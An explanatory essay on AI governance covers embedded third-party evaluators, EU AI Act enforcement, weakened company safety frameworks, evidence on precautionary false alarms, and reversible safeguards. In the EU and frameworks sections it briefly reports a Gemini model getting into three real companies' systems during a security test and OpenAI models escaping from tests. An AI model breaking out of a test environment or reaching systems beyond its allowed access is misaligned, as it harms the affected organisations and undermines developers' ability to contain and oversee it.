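A company that tests its own models can choose an easy test or keep quiet about a bad result. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff much the same access as employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Its other evaluators get less access. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

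It is too early to know whether the evaluators will prevent any accidents. Their access does not guarantee that the public will see everything they find, since Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November report. The financial cost is small for companies of this size, but skilled evaluators are scarce, and METR now has to supply them to two rivals at once.

The comparison with banks is generous, because bank examiners have legal powers and METR examines AI companies only by invitation. Even legal powers don't guarantee that anyone will fix a problem. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, and the US Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors hadn't done enough to make the bank act on them.

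Government institutes can draw on secret national security information that private evaluators lack, according to CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between Europe and the United States. CEPA also warns that companies could face a confusing patchwork of tests if every government writes its own.

### How the EU has used its new powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, after a year of technical discussions with developers. It can demand documents, examine models, order companies to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A company with annual sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

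So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk in the EU's legal sense (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies had received requests, which can lead to a formal investigation. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. No fine had become public by then.

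The incidents exposed a possible gap in the law. Google was involved as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. In September it disclosed that a Gemini model had got into three real companies' systems during a security test, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A model that escapes from a test may not be on the market yet, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers it. The voluntary Code of Practice partly fills the gap by asking companies to manage risks throughout development.

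The Commission may also lack the staff to check what companies tell it. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, found that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the policy organisation Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups also complained in an open letter that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, such as how much computation they used. They want the Commission to move from asking questions to evaluating models and, if necessary, fining companies and removing models from the market.

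Other parts of the Act will take effect later than planned. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The package did not delay the powers over general-purpose models. It also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The delay matters to people who think the main danger comes from harms already under way, because it gives companies more time to address discrimination and similar harms.

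### Company frameworks under competition

Most of the rules that the Commission and the American states enforce still depend on what companies write in their own frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, and to announce any adjustment.

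Anthropic went further in February 2026, dropping a promise not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that such one-sided promises made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also strengthened its disclosure commitments by promising regular public reports on risk.

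Other changes have made frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind added its lower "tracked" levels in April 2026. OpenAI began to require a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release, after its models escaped from tests that summer. Because it followed a failure, OpenAI's change is closer to reactive than anticipatory risk management, but the failure had done little damage.

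In September, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could prevent a "race to the bottom" (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). The record above gives some reason to doubt that industry practices would be enough. Anthropic explained its retreat by pointing to competitors. A rule that applied to all of them would have removed that reason, and a legislature can write one, though only for companies within its jurisdiction.

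### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Opponents of early safeguards often argue that governments panic about dangers that turn out to be imaginary. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is one of the few attempts to check this claim. Most of its case studies are about good warnings that people ignored, on substances such as leaded petrol and tobacco. But one chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, examines the opponents' claim.

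Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which critics claimed that a government had regulated as a precaution against a harm that never appeared. They checked each claim against the scientific evidence and what the government had done, and found only four false alarms: an American vaccination campaign against swine flu, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin and on irradiated food, and measures against a maize disease. In most of the other cases, the risk was real, scientists had not yet settled the question, or the government had never regulated. Others were trade-offs between one risk and another.

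The cases came from critics' complaints, so four out of 88, or about 5%, is the share of those complaints that held up. To find out how often precaution is mistaken, researchers would need a full list of precautionary measures, including those that nobody complained about. Hansen and Tickner also didn't count unsettled cases as false alarms. That is fair to regulators, but some of those cases may turn out to be false alarms, and proving that something is harmless can take decades.

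The agency's choice of case studies is open to a similar objection, because a collection of warnings that came true can show that ignoring a warning may be disastrous, but not how often warnings are right. Cambridge Network notes that the first volume, from 2001, described concerns that later evidence justified. Its researchers had also looked for false alarms but found none strong enough to include, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. One possible false alarm they left for later was the Y2K bug, the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000 because they stored only the last two digits of the year. Most computers kept working, but engineers had spent years repairing them, so people still disagree about how much of the work was necessary.

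The swine flu campaign shows how precaution can do harm. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new strain, and officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. That autumn, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people in about ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. The vaccine caused about 400 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse or kill, or roughly one for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Russell Alexander, a government adviser, had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the virus spread, which was close to an if-then commitment. The government would still have paid for the vaccine, but it would have avoided the injuries.

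Japan made a worse mistake after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, when it shut down all its reactors. Fossil fuels replaced nuclear power, electricity prices rose, and people heated their homes less. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimate that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014 in cities with 28% of Japan's population. They conclude that the shutdown contributed to more deaths than the accident. Their estimate doesn't account for any second accident the shutdown might have prevented. Japan could in principle have restarted the reactors at any time, but doing so was politically very hard, and most had still not restarted ten years later.

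### Do safety rules protect the leading companies?

Other critics share David Sacks's worry that fixed costs favour large companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to handle a complicated certification system, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes critics who see the large laboratories' safety letters as attempts to keep competitors out. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, takes Anthropic's warning seriously but says it should not become "cover for entrenching US labs or escalating rivalry with Beijing".

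Europe's privacy law is a precedent for this worry. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). A week after the EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation in 2018, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so concentration among suppliers rose 17%, and companies owned by Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising suppliers.

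Supporters of the frontier AI laws reply that the main duties apply only to the largest developers. California's threshold is $500 million in annual revenue, and the EU's duties on systemic risk cover only the most advanced models. If compliance cost, hypothetically, $5 million a year, that would be about 1% of revenue for a company just above California's threshold and 0.01% for a company with $50 billion in revenue. A start-up below the threshold would pay nothing. The most disadvantaged company would be one that had just grown past the threshold, but spending 1% of its revenue on compliance is unlikely to put it out of business.

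The reply is therefore fairly convincing for rules on testing and disclosure. It is less convincing for a licence that every new competitor would need, or for a restricted release in which a developer chooses who gets the best tools first. It also doesn't fully answer Chatham House's concern, which is partly about countries. Even if a rule exempted every small company, most governments could still depend on a few American laboratories.

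### Measures that are cheap and easy to undo

A safeguard is much cheaper if the government can drop it. In the earlier example, with a 2% chance of losing 1,000, acting now cost 14 on average. Suppose the government instead pays the 10 for the safeguard in instalments of 1 a year, learns after two years whether the danger is real, and stops paying if it isn't. It pays 2 in either case, and if the danger is real, it also pays the other 8 and loses the remaining 200. The average cost is then about 6.2.

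**cost of a safeguard that the government can drop = 2 + 0.02 × (8 + 200) = 6.16**

That is less than half of 14. When no usable warning is possible, such a safeguard would be worth buying even if the danger had only about a 0.25% chance of being real. For a safeguard with no way to stop paying, the chance had to be 1.25%. People whose estimates of the danger differ fivefold could therefore still agree to try it. The saving disappears if nobody learns anything in the two years, or if officials keep a useless rule because they are used to it. An expiry date helps with the second problem, because legislators then have to vote to keep the rule.

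| Measure | Who bears the main cost | How easily people can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Large developers and the officials who read the reports | Easily, by changing the law |
| Outside tests before release | Developers, and users who wait a little longer | Easily, unless the tests become a permanent licence |
| Filters on models that developers host | Researchers with legitimate questions | Within hours |
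| Restricted first release | Organisations outside the first group | Easily, by widening access |
| Forced withdrawal of a hosted model | The developer and all its customers | Quickly, though the lost time is gone |
| Long ban on publishing weights | Small laboratories, poorer countries and outside researchers | Legally easy, but work done without the models would be lost |

The first two measures suit the widest range of views. Supporters of early safeguards can accept them as a start, although Yudkowsky and Soares would consider them far too weak compared with a halt. People who prefer capability thresholds need the test results to apply those thresholds. Kapoor and Narayanan already support transparency rules and see some value in tests before release.

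Filters and restricted releases are nearly as easy to undo, but people who favour resilience have more reason to object to them, because they can keep useful tools from defenders. Developers could reduce this problem by giving verified hospitals, small utilities and independent researchers quick access, though somebody would have to pay for the verification.

Most of these measures don't address the gradual decline that some people fear. Incident reports would help more with that danger if governments also collected figures on jobs, lost skills and dependence on particular models. Companies and statistical offices already hold some of this information, so collecting it would cost little compared with delaying a model. A government could also stop if the figures proved useless.
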